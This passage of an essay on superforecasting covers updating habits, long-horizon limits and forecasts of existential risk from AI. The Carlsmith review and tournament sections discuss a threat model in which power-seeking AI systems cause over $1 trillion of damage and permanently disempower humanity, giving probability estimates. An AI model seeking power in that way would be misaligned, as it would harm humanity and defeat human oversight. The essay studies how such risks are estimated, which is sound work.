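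Their study is the most detailed test of whether people who make small, frequent updates are more accurate. It covers 515 people who forecast alone on 481 questions over the tournament's four years. The researchers randomly split each person's questions in half, measured updating habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this 50 times. They measured three habits: how often people changed a forecast, how large the changes were, and how often people re-entered the same number. The table shows the Brier scores their model predicts for untrained forecasters who are well below or well above average on one habit and average on the other two.

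| Habit | Low | Score | High | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question, including the first | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Average size of a change | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Share of entries that repeat the last forecast | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

People who made frequent, small changes did best. The study also clarifies Grant's figures. The average forecaster made 2.0 forecasts per question, including the first, or about one revision. Superforecasters made 5.1, or about four revisions.

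The frequency and size of updates seem to matter for different reasons. Frequent updaters' first forecasts were no better than anyone else's, but their last ones were much better. They also logged in more often and clicked on more news links, so some of their advantage may come from paying attention. People who made small changes were more accurate from the start, so they had less to correct.

Telling forecasters to make smaller changes would therefore be a mistake. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated people's final forecasts as if every change had been up to 30% smaller, and the scores got worse by as much as 4%. Making the changes 20–30% larger improved scores by only 0.3%. About 65% of forecasters would have done better with larger changes, and 25% with smaller ones.

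The project's randomised training provides the best evidence about cause. Trained forecasters made changes that were 12% smaller and updated about 15% more often, although the second difference could be due to chance. In Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*, Atanasov explains that the training never told people to make small updates. Its lesson on averaging, for example, taught them to combine two polls with different leaders instead of picking one. The researchers estimate that smaller changes account for 29% of the training's benefit. But they randomised only the training, not the size of the changes, so better first forecasts could have produced both the smaller changes and the better scores.

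Good Judgment's *Who will win the 2020 United States presidential election?* (2021) includes an example of a small update. On 28 September 2020, one of its forecasters commented that they were "increasing on Biden a bit" after the release of Trump's tax records and a rise in Covid cases. The next day a forecaster wrote that the first debate would change no minds.

In his best-known revision, Beugoms moved at least 48 points in about three months, while the average change was 20 points in the main sample and 11 among superforecasters. Grant reports only the starting forecast and the level it had reached by September, so Beugoms may have moved in many small steps. If he made one or two large jumps, that was still better than moving up slowly from a bad starting point. Kokotajlo summarizes Tetlock's advice as usually making many small updates, with an occasional big one when the situation calls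 for it.

The case for small changes is also weakest for the kind of question Beugoms became known for. In the tournament, 73% of the questions that the researchers could classify asked whether something would happen by a deadline, and it didn't. A forecaster could do well on these by lowering the probability a little every week as time ran out. On the remaining questions, including those about who would win an election, Atanasov and colleagues found a much weaker link between small changes and accuracy, which could have been due to chance.

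## Where the method runs out: thin knowledge, long horizons and events without precedent

Beugoms did badly on the British general election of December 2019, although for a while he had the right answer. In late August he thought the Conservatives had decent odds of winning a majority, and that Labour's position on Brexit would hurt it more than people expected. Few other forecasters agreed. He told Good Judgment that he wasn't confident enough in his knowledge of British electoral politics to stick with the forecast for long. The Conservatives won a majority of 80 seats.

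At first he was annoyed that he had missed a chance to stand out from the crowd. On reflection, he decided he had understood the election only superficially and had relied too much on the polls to make up for it. He knew very little, for example, about opinion on Brexit in the marginal seats, the constituencies that more than one party had a real chance of winning. Britain elects its MPs from 650 constituencies, so three extra points in the national polls can bring a party dozens of seats or almost none, depending on where its new voters live.

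Beugoms had also disagreed with the consensus about Trump in 2015, but in that case he could check whether Trump's support was broad. In Britain he did not know enough to test his hunch, so moving back towards the crowd was reasonable, even though it made his forecast less accurate. Reading more about the marginal seats might have given him the knowledge he needed, and within four months he could see from the result what he had missed.

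Forecasters can't rely on either remedy when an event is decades away or has no precedent. Beugoms does not appear to have commented publicly on such events, including the future of AI, so other superforecasters' estimates can't be taken as his.

### Why these questions are harder

Forecasters usually start from a reference class, adjust as news arrives and improve by scoring their forecasts. Each step is difficult when the question is whether AI will cause human extinction this century. A forecaster could compare advanced AI with earlier technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, or with the arrival of a more capable species, which has often gone badly for other species. These comparisons lead to very different starting estimates, and forecasters have no agreed way to choose between them.

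Forecasters of existential risk also have little to update on. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the field has "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". An election forecaster gets new polls every week, but nobody knows which events of the next few years would be good signs of an extinction in 2090. Such a forecast can't be scored for decades, or at all if the extinction happens.

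The Brier score also does little to penalise errors about very small probabilities. If the true chance of a disaster is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%, the error adds an expected penalty of 2 × (0.001 − 0.01)², or about 0.00016. A tenfold error about the survival of humanity would therefore barely affect anyone's ranking. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend a logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If the disaster occurs, a forecast of 1% scores −4.6, a forecast of 0.1% scores −6.9, and a forecast of zero scores minus infinity. This score penalises overconfidence properly, but it can't be calculated until outcomes are known, and distinguishing a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk would take hundreds of comparable cases.

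The three researchers use reciprocal scoring as a substitute for outcomes. Organisers assign skilled forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The teams learn their scores within days. However, two teams that share a mistake can predict each other perfectly, so the method is only as good as the forecasters' common judgement. The researchers accept this and want to check the scores against real outcomes wherever possible.

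A long horizon alone does not make forecasting hopeless. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. One set concerned which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. They measured how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it didn't, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. At 25 years, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89.

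Those are excellent results, and the specialists' advantage grew as the forecasts looked further ahead, which fits Beugoms's complaint about his thin knowledge of Britain. But nuclear proliferation is slow, and by 1988 forecasters had four decades of cases to study. The researchers think their questions were probably easier than those in other tournaments. The measure shows only how well forecasters ranked the cases, so someone could score 0.97 with probabilities that were all ten times too high. Older forecasts offer little help. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, which summarises a review for the funder Open Philanthropy, reports that they are often too vague to check and seldom include probabilities.

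### The review of Carlsmith's argument

One way to handle an event without precedent is to break it into steps. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at Open Philanthropy, did this in a report on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Good Judgment, with funding from Open Philanthropy, then asked superforecasters to review the report. Twenty-one first worked alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where 12 more joined them. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), Carlsmith compares the group's final medians with his own estimates. The estimate for each step assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

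| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people still want to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
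| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' figures gives a 42% chance that people will have powerful AI, strong reasons to use it and serious difficulty making it safe. This is twice the 21% from Carlsmith's figures. The superforecasters' lower estimate of the overall risk comes entirely from the later steps. If those first three conditions hold, their figures imply a 0.5% chance of existential catastrophe, while Carlsmith's imply about 25%. There are no past cases of AI disempowering humanity from which to count a base rate, so a forecaster's general outlook has the most influence on these later steps.

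The estimates also depend on how the questions are asked. Multiplying all six of the superforecasters' medians gives 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate. This needn't be an arithmetical mistake, because the product of medians does not generally equal the median of the products. On separate questions, the group gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from it by 2200. Together those figures imply a risk of at least 2.4%, although over a much longer period.

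Carlsmith lowered his estimate of the risk somewhat, but not by much. He gives three reasons:

- The reviewers' written arguments had not changed his mind.
- He was unsure how far to defer to bare numbers, especially on long-term questions where superforecasters' record "is less proven".
- He already knew that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did, and had allowed for this.

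Carlsmith's point about the track record is his strongest, because these forecasters earned their status on questions that closed within months. The weakness of their written arguments matters less because, as he acknowledges, good forecasters may be better at weighing considerations than at explaining the weights. He also notes that if higher numbers from the group would have made him more worried, lower numbers have to make him less worried. He adds that the last step is largely a matter of ethics, on which forecasting skill gives no special authority. But replacing the superforecasters' 40% for that step with his 95% would still leave the product of their figures at only 0.5%.

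### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tested on a larger scale whether argument could settle such disagreements. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on nuclear war, pandemics, AI and other threats, who made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade each other. The institute paid for persuasive explanations and for predicting other participants' views.

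The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. For extinction from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives medians of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. The groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which has a longer history to argue from.

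Four months of discussion barely moved either side. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when an embarrassing result is unlikely. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, which is consistent with that explanation. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies to written comments and having forgotten the details by then.

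Both medians are imperfect measures of what their groups believe. Readers discussing the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, where concern about AI is common. Question wording can also change the estimates. In an accompanying survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered extinction estimates by a factor of about a million. Superforecasters are more used to probabilities than the public and may be less affected, but the tournament did not test this.

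### Where AI progress outran the forecasts

The tournament also included short-range questions, and 38 of the 172 had resolved by September 2025. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the institute reports the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
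| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. The four errors are not independent, because they all stem from the same rapid improvement in language models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt in which superforecasters and AI experts also underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH.

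Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Both were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters therefore do not always underestimate technological change. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change and extending the current trend.

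Forecasters have since raised their expectations of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of that year. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that can do at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, for no more than five times the cost. The median superforecaster and the median expert both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the superforecasters' median date is 2047 and the experts' is 2050.

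A superforecaster who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2047 at 40%. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. The comparison is rough because the tests differ, but the institute found a similar shift among people who answered the same question twice. On a ten-point scale of AI's likely impact by 2040, superforecasters' average expectation rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, about twice the experts' increase.

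Even the new forecasts may have been too cautious. The median superforecaster expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

### What the misses imply about extinction

An estimate of extinction risk from AI depends on whether powerful enough AI arrives in time and what happens if it does. The benchmark results are mainly evidence about whether it arrives. In the Carlsmith review, superforecasters already gave an 80% chance that powerful AI would be possible by 2070. Raising that alone to 100% would increase their overall estimate only from 1% to 1.25%. Timing mattered more to the tournament's superforecasters, who more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk when told to assume AGI by 2070. Quadrupling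 0.38% would give about 1.5%, which is still half the AI experts' figure.

Faster progress could also make the outcome worse by leaving less time to adapt. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. This gives superforecasters a reason to raise their extinction estimates after progress has beaten expectations. It doesn't show by how much, because these are experts' opinions about a less extreme disaster.

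The misses also weaken the case for deferring to superforecasters about AI, but they don't show that the more worried experts are right about extinction. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The people most and least concerned about AI had largely agreed on the shorter-run indicators, so the results on those indicators do little to show which group is right about extinction.

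The next group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%. If he has, the superforecasters' median forecast will score 1.96 and the experts' 1.66, which are both terrible scores; otherwise both will be close to zero.
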